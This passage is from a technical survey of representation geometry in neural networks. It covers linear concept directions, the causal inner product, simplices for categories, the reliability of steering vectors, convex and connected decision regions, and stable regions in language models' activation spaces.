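where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula amounts to whitening those vectors. For the four words, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 2). The inner product of the gender and language steps comes out as 0, although their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.45. Multiplying the gender step by the inverse gives (4, −2), the clean steering vector, and the same multiplication works for every concept that meets the assumptions.

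Training does not pick out this inner product, because the softmax step, like any purely linear step, allows the coordinates to change without changing the output. The covariance formula gives the same value in any coordinates, as other whitened dot products do, but it is still partly a convention. The orthogonality requirement leaves d numbers free in d dimensions, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and take the simplest option.

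They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each concept, they computed the direction from all but one of its word pairs and checked whether the remaining pair aligned with it. The pairs aligned much better than random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. Most of the concept directions were nearly orthogonal to one another under the causal inner product, apart from related groups such as verb forms. The direction from French to Spanish, computed from single words, also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. In the steering test, adding enough of the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

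The steering result shows less than it appears to, because at this point in the network the change in log-odds follows arithmetically from the unembedding vectors and is the same for every context. The result confirms that those vectors have the required structure, but it doesn't show how earlier layers compute. The same limit applies to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which traces linear structure to the softmax, the training objective and a bias of gradient descent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* warns that both theories cover only the last layer, though researchers often apply them to the middle ones.

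Relying on word pairs is also limiting. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs and one pair can stand for several concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, give the example of "king" and "queen", which are also playing cards.

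### Categories as simplices, hierarchies as right angles

"Dog" has no non-animal counterpart, so the feature "is an animal" has no counterfactual pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to such features, using coordinates in which the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product.

Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without favouring any one animal. If "dog" had a larger dot product with the vector than "cat", adding it would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, and with a suitable choice of origin every other word has a dot product of zero. The shared value also fixes the vector's length, which the earlier theory left open, so the vector can be added to and subtracted from others.

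By the same reasoning, adding the animal vector should not change the odds of a bird against a mammal, so the animal vector must be orthogonal to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. For example, if animal is (1, 0, 0), mammal is (1, 1, 0) and bird is (1, 0, 1), then bird minus mammal is (0, −1, 1) and mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), both orthogonal to animal. The mammal vector is only 45 degrees from the animal vector because it contains the animal vector as a component. In this account, the differences between vectors in a hierarchy are orthogonal to the parent concept's vector, although the vectors themselves overlap considerably.

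A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, is represented by the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. This set is usually a simplex, the simplest solid with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same work, states that the set is a simplex when, for every split of probability among the k values, some context can produce that split. Such a split has k − 1 independent log-odds, so the vectors need k − 1 independent differences, which makes the set a simplex. Results from classification networks also give reason to expect this shape. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that the final-layer vectors of each category in these networks converge to the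 corners of a simplex, an effect called neural collapse, and that later theory extends this to next-token prediction.

Park and colleagues tested the account on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they randomly shuffled the unembedding vectors, the held-out members also scored about 0.

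They also measured the effect of adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors. On average, the log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by −0.06. The second change varied considerably across word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than three.

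Golechha and colleagues repeated the geometric analysis with categories that should not show the same patterns. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the sadness vector, although joy and sadness are opposites. Five categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", formed simplices as the animals had. Even random, untrained unembedding vectors produced both patterns.

Their explanation starts from an extreme case in which a model has as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening would then make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and every invented hierarchy would pass. Suppose an arbitrary category contains just three tokens, whose vectors a, b and c are orthogonal and have length one. The category's vector is (a + b + c)/3, which has a dot product of 1/3 with each member and therefore with itself. A subcategory that contains only the first token has the vector a. The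 difference a − (a + b + c)/3 has a dot product of 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 with the category's vector, as the theory predicts, although the category means nothing. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are still nearly orthogonal. In 2,000 dimensions, their cosine similarity typically differs from zero by about 0.02.

In the conference version of their paper, Park and colleagues ran a control in which they drew the words for each category separately, so that the words for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those for "animal". With the trained vectors, the difference between child and parent stayed nearly orthogonal to the parent. With shuffled vectors, the cosine between the two was about −0.2. For a parent p and a child c, the dot product p·(c − p) equals p·c − p·p, which is zero only if the component of c along p equals p. So the control does show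 that the words of a subcategory share a component with other words of the larger category.

A second control, which uses a randomly chosen parent, is much weaker. When the parent is unrelated, p·c is near zero, which leaves roughly −p·p, and this is negative for any nonzero vector.

The held-out words are the best evidence that each category has a direction, since whitening cannot make an arbitrary category predict its unseen members. The simplices add almost nothing, because nonsense categories form them too. The result for joy and sadness does not contradict the theory, which assigns zero to every word outside a category. However, this means that the geometry cannot distinguish the opposite of a concept from something unrelated to it.

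### Separability, constant direction, addition and steering

Papers on the hypothesis often conflate four claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) defines three of them separately. Here, h and h′ are the activation vectors of two inputs that differ in only one concept.

- *Separability*: a flat boundary divides the vectors with one value of the concept from those with the other.
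- *Constant direction*: h′ − h = αv, where v is the same for every pair and the number α may vary.
- *Additivity*: h′ − h = v for every pair, so one can build the vector for a combination of concepts by adding their separate vectors.
- *Steering*: adding v to h while the network runs changes the output as if the concept had changed.

Additivity implies a constant direction, but neither of them implies separability, and separability implies neither. Four invented layouts of the same adult and young animals show this:

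| Cat → kitten | Dog → puppy | Separable | Constant direction | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → (1, 2) | (3, 1) → (5, 2) | yes | no | no |
| (1, 1) → (1, 2) | (3, 1) → (3, 4) | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 1) → (1, 2) | (3, 1) → (3, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) → (1, 2) | (1, 3) → (1, 4) | no | yes | yes |

In the last layout, the four points lie on one line in the order cat, kitten, dog, puppy. Adding (0, 1) to either adult's point gives the point for its young, but no straight line separates the adults from the young.

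Steering has no column because it depends on what later layers do with the vector. In the small adding network described earlier, the first hidden unit holds i + j exactly, but changing that unit has no effect on the output.

For a concept with many values, a helix shows how far reading and moving can come apart. Suppose that a quantity t has the activation vector

h(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

On the helix (t, cos t, sin t), a probe that takes the first coordinate recovers t without error, but a step that works at one point can fail at another. The step from t = 0 to t = π is (π, −2, 0). Adding it again should lead to the point for 2π, which is (2π, 1, 0), but it leads to (2π, −3, 0), four units away. The probe would still output 2π, so its output would not reveal the error. The only fixed vectors that move every point on the helix to another point on it are whole turns, such as (2π, 0, 0).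 The direction of travel also changes with t. It is (1, −sin t, cos t), and half a turn later it is at right angles to what it was.

More generally, a probe measures only a few directions, and the path of activation vectors can take any shape in the others. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* makes this point in its own terms. The example is fairly realistic, because several language models arrange numbers in a spiral.

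### Probes and steering vectors inside the network

Most practical work concerns middle layers, where the softmax theory does not apply. In one much-cited success, researchers found a linear code for the board in a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer. Earlier linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece had reached only 62 to 75%, which seemed to be evidence against a linear representation. A failed probe may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of labels.

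*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books among the concepts that models have been found to represent linearly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it steered the model's text towards the bridge. But in two other language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, and none for rarer combinations, such as a company and its chief executive.

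A concept can also have more than one direction, each covering only part of its range. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* reports two probes for the distance between gripper and target in MolmoBot, a robot-control network. One probe covers distances under 15 cm and the other covers 15 to 70 cm. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.04. Erasing 32 directions for long distances reduced the variance that the long-distance probe explained from 84% to almost nothing, while the short-distance probe still explained 71%. On artificial data with a single direction for distance, the same procedure gave probes with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so the method itself does not cause the split.

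Steering vectors often work on average but have little effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations for answers with and without a behaviour. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as this average. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer lay further apart along the steering vector.

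Braun concludes that steering fails when a fixed shift is too simple to approximate a behaviour's non-linear representation well. The correlations fit that conclusion, since we would expect them if some behaviours come closer than others to having a constant direction. However, a weak or noisy signal would also lower both agreement and separation, even if the representation were not curved.

Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. This could happen if the output score were a linear function w·h of the layer's vector h. Adding αv would then change the score by αw·v, so two vectors with the same component along w would have the same effect, however much they differed otherwise. We therefore cannot tell from successful steering which direction represents the concept.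 The change αw·v also does not depend on h, so under a linear score every input would respond equally. The uneven effects that researchers observe must therefore come from non-linear steps in the later layers.

### One direction for "three" across different scenes

Sonthalia and colleagues tested the constant-direction claim in 46 image encoders, using concepts that appear in visually unrelated settings. The number three, for instance, can be a handwritten digit, three raised fingers, three rendered spheres or three dots. If an encoder has one direction for the change from two to three, that direction should be the same in all of these settings.

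Photographs rarely come in exact counterfactual pairs, so they matched each image of "two" with an image of "three" from the same setting, minimizing the total distance between partners. They then used cosine similarity to compare each pair's displacement with the average of the other displacements in its setting and with the average from a different setting. Random pairs of images served as the baseline.

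Within a setting, 99.1% of the tests across ten concepts beat the baseline. Across settings only 52.2% did, and the figure varied widely by concept:

| Change | Within a setting | Across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young → old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two → three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the visual cues for a horse, such as its shape, and for old age, such as wrinkles, stay the same across settings, while three dots and a handwritten 3 share no visual features.

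The high figures within settings are weak evidence for a constant direction, so the real test is the comparison across settings. No matter how the images are matched, the average displacement from twos to threes equals the difference between the mean vectors of the two groups. Individual displacements will therefore tend to point in the direction of that difference whenever the means differ clearly, a condition only slightly stronger than separability.

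Even there, a model can beat the baseline without its directions coinciding. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, beat it for all 12 combinations of settings for two and three, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29, or angles of 73 to 85 degrees. An encoder trained only to classify images failed to beat the baseline in 8 of the 12. SigLIP, also trained with captions, gave the best example of a shared direction, with cosines of about 0.5 between dots and spheres.

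For every concept, encoders with more consistent directions within settings also had more consistent directions across settings. Where the directions agreed better, a direction from one setting also sorted images from another more accurately. So some encoders partly have a shared direction for an abstract concept, but the classifier shows that a network can separate two from three in each setting without one.

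### Which changes of coordinates count as irrelevant

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims. Each member depends on which changes of coordinates one treats as mere changes of description. A group, in this context, is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and Yao and colleagues compare three:

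- Affine transformations, h → Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t is a shift. The uneven stretch of the rectangle was one.
- Similarities, in which A is a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling, so that angles survive.
- Isometries, which leave out the scaling, so that lengths survive too.

The larger the group under which a claim survives, the less the claim owes to a particular choice of coordinates.

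Researchers use "direction" for both displacements and probes, which change differently under these transformations. A displacement v between two activation vectors becomes Av, while a probe w, as with the stretched rectangle, becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. If A = diag(1, 10), the displacement (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) and the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1). Their dot product is still 2, so the probe's response to the displacement is unchanged. But their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.20, so two vectors that were identical before the transformation look nearly unrelated after it.

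In other versions of the hypothesis, a vector is a sum of directions, as in a sparse autoencoder, or a concept may occupy a plane, as the days of the week do. Under an affine transformation, each direction in the sum transforms like a displacement and the coefficients stay the same, while a plane becomes another plane. The version that allows planes is compatible with circular concepts, which a single direction cannot represent.

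None of these versions is stated in terms of angles or lengths. Researchers introduce those when they gather evidence, by reporting a cosine or choosing a steering strength. Yao and colleagues find that the assumptions can change partway through a study. In a well-known analysis of how chat models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed one average difference vector and used it in two ways. They added it to activation vectors, so its length affected the result. They also removed the part of each activation vector that lay along it, which depends only on the line it defines. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues object only to the inference that the two results support the same claim about a single refusal direction.

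The network's design also limits the choice of group. Yao and colleagues, like Karasan, insist that the group include every change of coordinates that preserves the network's outputs. Attention, for example, compares tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In the basic design, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves these dot products unchanged, so the angles between keys are arbitrary. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. It could therefore discard different tokens in two versions of a model that otherwise have identical outputs, even if it works well in practice.

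One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and its angles are facts about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that these facts describe those weights and need checking in other training runs before anyone generalises from them. Another objection is that they merely relabel familiar assumptions. They respond by citing the dispute over orthogonal concepts, which depends on the choice of inner product.

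Whether the angle between two concept vectors is well defined depends largely on the layer. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the permitted coordinate changes preserve angles, so the angle between two displacements is well defined. The angle between two keys is not. At the softmax, the ordinary angle depends on arbitrary coordinates, while the causal inner product gives a stable angle by assuming which concepts are independent. Even a stable angle can be uninformative. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, and whitening makes near-orthogonality more likely still, so a right angle between two concepts is weak evidence that the network treats them as independent. A cosine well away from zero is less likely to arise by chance, although a few dominant coordinates can produce one.

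## Position: convex and connected concept regions

A direction describes how to change a concept but not where the concept ends, since one can add the same vector any number of times. An older view treats a concept as a region, and an input is an instance of the concept if its point lies inside the region. The best-known version is the theory of conceptual spaces, which the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has developed since about 1990 to describe human thought.

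The axes of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue, weight or sweetness, and each object is a point. Axes that belong together, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, form a domain. Natural concepts are roughly those that children learn without much instruction and that many languages have a word for. Gärdenfors's central claim is that these concepts are convex regions, so if two shades both count as red, every shade on the straight line between them should too.

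### The argument from prototypes

According to prototype theory, people decide what category an object belongs to by comparing it with typical examples, or prototypes. Suppose that each object goes to the category with the nearest prototype. A point x is then closer to prototype p than to prototype q if

‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖²

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling ‖x‖² leaves

2x·(q − p) < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

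Under Euclidean distance, the points closer to a prototype p than to a rival prototype fill one side of a flat boundary, so they form a convex region. The category of p is the overlap of these regions, one for each rival, and an overlap of convex regions is convex.

Such categories are also easy to learn. A few examples are enough to estimate a prototype, and the prototypes then determine the category of every other point in the space. *A potential theory approach to an algorithm of conceptual space partitioning* (Urban and Grzelińska, 2017) quotes Gärdenfors's claim that dividing a space in this way speeds up learning.

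The proof needs ordinary straight-line distance, with the same weight for every prototype. If p is at (0, 0), q is at (3, 0), and distances to p count double, then the category of p is the inside of a circle of radius 2 around (−1, 0), and the category of q is everything outside it. That outer region contains (−4, 0) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint, so it isn't convex.

City-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, can also produce non-convex regions. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the points (2.5, 0) and (0.5, 4) are both closer to the first prototype, but their midpoint (1.5, 2) is closer to the second, at a distance of 2.5 against 3.5.

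*A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández-Conde, 2017) concludes that convexity should not be required, because all the arguments for it rest on controversial assumptions. Gärdenfors replied that convexity is an empirical hypothesis and goes further than prototype theory. "Heavy" and "light", for instance, have no typical example but still correspond to convex regions.

Convexity is best supported as an empirical hypothesis within a single domain. Gerhard Jäger gave an evolutionary argument that the meanings of property words, such as colour terms, should become convex. Strößner, in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, accepts that argument but points out that it does not easily extend to most nouns, because their meanings involve several domains. An apple, for example, has a colour, a shape and a taste, each in a different domain.

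Qualities from different domains also vary together. A one-year-old 75 cm tall and a twelve-year-old 150 cm tall are both children. Under city-block distance, every point in the rectangle with these two at opposite corners lies between them, so a convex concept of "child" would have to include a one-year-old 150 cm tall. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, replace convexity with the weaker condition that concepts be star-shaped. A star-shaped concept has a centre and contains everything between that centre and each of its members. Urban and Grzelińska keep a form of convexity but replace straight segments with geodesics, the shortest paths within the space.

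Convexity also depends on the choice of axes. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Grue is not convex when the axes are hue and time, which might explain why no language has a word for it, but other axes would make it convex. Gärdenfors answers that only natural qualities can serve as axes. A critic has objected that the choice of axes, rather than convexity, then distinguishes natural concepts from unnatural ones. Part of this problem does not arise for neural networks, because training determines each layer's space. The remaining choice of coordinates matters less for convexity than for distance, since every invertible linear change of coordinates preserves convexity.

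### Graded membership

Many concepts have no sharp edge. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, therefore let a concept assign each point z a degree of membership c(z) between 0 and 1. Their counterpart of convexity is the condition

c(tz + (1 − t)z′) ≥ c(z)^t · c(z′)^(1−t)

for any two points z and z′ and any t from 0 to 1. It implies that a point between two others never has a lower degree of membership than both of them. If the only degrees are 0 and 1, the condition reduces to ordinary convexity. A bell curve satisfies it too.

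Shaikh and colleagues built a network that represents every concept as a bell curve, and trained it on simple pictures of coloured shapes. On new pictures it identified colour, size, shape and vertical position with at least 97% accuracy. Without being given the order of each quality's values, it placed "medium" between "small" and "large" and arranged seven colours in rainbow order. The experiment shows that a network can learn convex concepts when its design requires them to be convex, but not whether such concepts arise without that requirement.

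### Connected regions, and the effect of "and" and "or"

Every convex region is connected, because the segment between any two of its points is a path inside it. The reverse is false, since the arch made by bending the invented rectangle is connected but not convex. Star-shaped regions are also connected, since a path through the centre joins any two points.

Suppose that, in the original rectangle, cats lie to the left of x = 2 and young animals lie above y = 1.5. "Cat and young" is the upper left quarter of the plane, which is convex. "Cat or young" is an L-shape, which is not convex because it contains (1, 0) and (4, 2) but not their midpoint (2.5, 1), which belongs to adult dogs. "Kitten or adult dog" is not connected, because it consists of two opposite quarters.

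Combining two convex regions with "and" always gives a convex region, because a line segment that stays inside both regions stays inside their overlap. Hernández-Conde objects that combining convex properties can produce a concept that isn't convex. This can happen when one property limits another, as in the concept "child", but not when the concept is simply the overlap of the two regions.

### Two measures of convexity

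Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, developed two scores for how convex a class's decision region is at a given layer. A decision region is the set of points that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not. Many of the networks they studied were trained without labels and so had no classes. For these, they used the predictions of a linear probe on the last layer.

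The graph score uses only activation vectors that real inputs produce. Tětková and colleagues linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours, with each link as long as the straight-line distance between the two. They then sampled pairs of vectors from the same class, found the shortest path along the links between each pair, and calculated the share of intermediate vectors that belonged to the class. A path with four intermediate vectors, three of them in the class, scores 0.75. A pair scores 1 if the two are direct neighbours and 0 if no path connects them. The layer's score is the average over pairs and classes.

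To compute the Euclidean score, Tětková and colleagues placed ten equally spaced points on the straight segment between the activation vectors of each pair from a class. They fed these points, which no input had produced, through the rest of the network and calculated the share it still assigned to the class. The score is therefore a small intervention experiment that tests, for example, whether the network classifies points between two cat activations as cat.

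The two scores can disagree. An arch-shaped class can have a poor Euclidean score but a perfect graph score, because the links follow the curve. The opposite can happen when a class forms two clusters inside one convex region, because the shortest graph path between the clusters may run through a neighbouring class.

The two scores also differ in how much they depend on the choice of coordinates. The Euclidean score stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the rest of the network adjusts to match. The graph score depends on which points are neighbours, so only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are sure to preserve it. The graph score is therefore partly arbitrary in a ReLU hidden layer, because the scale of each neuron there is arbitrary.

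### Why the last layer is convex by construction

Let s_k(h) = w_k·h + b_k be the score that a classifier's final linear layer gives to class k. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the class with the highest score wins. Suppose that class k wins at two points a and b. At any point between them,

s_k(ta + (1 − t)b) = t·s_k(a) + (1 − t)·s_k(b)

The same holds for every other class. Since class k has the higher score at both ends, it has the higher score at every point between them, so its region is convex.

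The nearest prototype to a vector h is the p_k with the highest value of p_k·h − ‖p_k‖²/2, so sorting points by their nearest prototype is the same as applying a linear layer with weights p_k and biases −‖p_k‖²/2 and picking the highest output. Any other network that classifies by the highest output of a final linear layer also has convex regions in that layer's input space, even before training. In a language model, for example, the final vectors for which "queen" is the most likely next token form a convex region.

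The proof covers only the classes the network assigns. If the network mistakes some dogs for cats, the actual dogs can be scattered across both regions.

### Results in five domains

The last layer always has a Euclidean score of 100%, so only the Euclidean scores of earlier layers and the graph scores are informative. Tětková and colleagues measured both scores before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of the whole network on labelled examples. They also measured recall, the fraction of a class's members that the network recognises. The last column below gives the share of the variation in recall after fine-tuning that is explained by a straight-line fit to the graph score before fine-tuning. It comes from the supplement to the journal version of their paper, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025).

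| Domain | Network | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Variation in later recall explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 | 25% | 69% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 12% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 18% |

In every domain, the real labels scored far higher than random labels. This is a weak test, because neighbouring points tend to belong to the same class, and any labelling that followed the clusters in the data would also score higher than random labels.

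Fine-tuning generally raised both scores. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. Scores also tended to rise from layer to layer. In RoBERTa before fine-tuning, however, the graph score stayed roughly constant while the Euclidean score climbed steeply in the second half of the network. Some of that climb is inevitable, since the Euclidean score has to reach 100% at the end.

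The graph score often stayed well below 100% even in the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest that this happens because the points of a class form separate clusters, or because two similar newsgroup topics lie so close together that the shortest path passes through both. A convex region can therefore contain data that do not form one compact group.

The paper's most ambitious claim is that classes that are more convex before fine-tuning are easier to learn. The correlations with later recall were only 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, or 5 to 6% of the variation, though the paper describes the association as strong. The figure of 69% for wrist movements comes from only four classes. Pooling all five domains gives 27%, but Tětková and colleagues warn that scores from different domains are not comparable. Jensen (2025) says in *Peeking inside AI brains*, the university's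 announcement of the paper, that convexity can predict how well a model will perform, but these correlations suggest it does so only slightly. Distinctive classes might also be both more convex and easier to recognise, without convexity helping at all.

The graph score was better at comparing different groupings of the same images. In the supplement, Tětková and colleagues grouped 5,000 photographs in 24 ways using standard clustering methods. The graph score correlated at 0.91 with a measure of how well each grouping matched the true labels. The silhouette coefficient, an older measure that compares distances within and between clusters, correlated at 0.86.

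In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity in vision transformers correlated with how closely the models matched people's behaviour.

### Whether a class is one piece

A class that is convex at the last layer need not be convex in input space. A ReLU network divides its input space into convex cells and computes a linear function on each. The part of a class inside one cell is convex, but the whole class is a union of such parts, which can be in separate pieces. In principle, a deep network can approximate a region of any shape, including a disconnected one.

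Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, studied the regions that image classifiers learn in input space and concluded that they were connected. The evidence for such a claim is a path from one image to another along which the predicted class never changes. Such a path proves that the two images lie in the same piece, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they lie in different pieces, since there are too many possible paths to try.

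The result has consequences for representation spaces because a layer is a continuous function, so it maps a path of inputs to a path of activation vectors. If the inputs of a class are connected, their activation vectors are connected at every layer. A layer can also map disconnected sets of inputs to a connected set of activation vectors, so connected activation vectors don't imply connected inputs.

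The examples of a class can form separate clusters even if the classifier's region for that class is connected. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, a paper on how brains might implement deep learning, a two-dimensional map of handwritten digits shows 2s with a loop and 2s without one as two clusters, with a cluster of 7s between them. Such maps can distort shapes, but the gap between the 2s is plausible. A classifier's region for "2" could still join the two clusters through images that nobody has drawn.

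Researchers can also train a classifier to form simpler regions. The review *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* describes a method by Chen and colleagues that uses persistent homology to rank the separate pieces of a decision boundary by importance. Training then penalises a boundary that is more complicated than necessary.

### Stable regions in language models

A language model has no short list of classes, but its output may still divide the space into regions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for them by moving in a straight line from one activation vector to another. They took the vectors A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token. They then replaced A with

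A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final vector had moved from its original value. If those layers were linear, this distance would grow in exact proportion to α.

For pairs of dissimilar prompts, the output changed unevenly. With one pair, which began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost even rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar prompts share one.

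They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models. It was almost absent in untrained models and sharpened during training. Interpolating after the seventh layer of one model gave a smoother curve that still jumped near the middle. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

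Stable regions appear to be much larger than the cells on which a network is linear. During a typical interpolation, the output jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of last-layer neurons changed sign.

The jump is good evidence that later layers produce similar outputs for a range of nearby vectors. The evidence that these regions reflect meaning is weaker. "Very" and "in" differ mainly in which words can follow them, so the regions may reflect the next token more than the topic. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts also differed less. Janiak and colleagues divided each distance by its value at α = 1, so the curves for a tiny change within one region and a large change between two regions both end at 1. The experiment also doesn't show that the regions are convex. Testing that would require many pairs of points from the same region, as in the Euclidean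 score.

### Regions with their own directions

If a space has regions, a direction may carry meaning only within one of them. In the bent rectangle, cat lies at (−1, 0), kitten at (−2, 0), dog at (1, 0) and puppy at (2, 0). The step from adult to young therefore points left in the cat region and right in the dog region.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe language models in this way, using a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers. It writes each activation vector as

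x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centroid of region k, the columns of W_k are a few of that region's directions, z gives the distance to move along each, and ε is noise. For the bent rectangle, the cat region would have centroid (−1.5, 0) and direction (−1, 0), and the dog region would have centroid (1.5, 0) and direction (1, 0).

Each region is a bell curve in many dimensions, stretched along its own directions, so membership is graded and satisfies the condition that Shaikh and colleagues use. But assigning each vector to its most probable region can produce cells that are not convex. A narrow bell curve in the middle of a broad one leaves a hole in the broad one's cell, much as unequal weights did for the two prototypes.

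Shafran and colleagues fitted such models to 100 million activation vectors from each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten directions in each. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National". Its centroid made words like "Museum" and "Championship" more likely, and its separate directions did the same for words related to sports leagues or committees. Other regions covered a broad theme, such as genres of fiction. A large concept such as emotion was spread over several neighbouring regions. A language model judged that 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A concept that spans several regions is a union of them, so it may not be convex.

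Shafran and colleagues tested whether the model uses these parts. The benchmark they used requires a method to locate one variable inside the network and change the output by editing it. The four variables are the continent, country and language associated with a place, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DBM picks out individual neurons, and DAS learns a subspace for each variable from labelled examples. The scores below are percentages.

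| Model and variable | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of factor analyzers | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
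| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks. Part of the margin may be because Shafran and colleagues fitted these mixtures to the benchmark's own training examples.

In a further test on Gemma, Shafran and colleagues allowed the method to use only the centroids. The scores for continent, language and country stayed about the same, at 86, 64 and 59, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The region a vector lies in is therefore enough to edit facts about a place, but the position of an answer depends on where the vector lies within its region.

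They also compared steering methods. With a centroid μ, they replaced the activation vector h by (1 − α)h + αμ, which moves h towards μ and reaches it at α = 1. With a sparse autoencoder, they added a multiple of a direction to h, which has no natural stopping point. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. Centroids roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and improved it by about a third on Llama, except in Llama's eighth layer. Centroids also beat vectors computed as the difference between two averages in most settings. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

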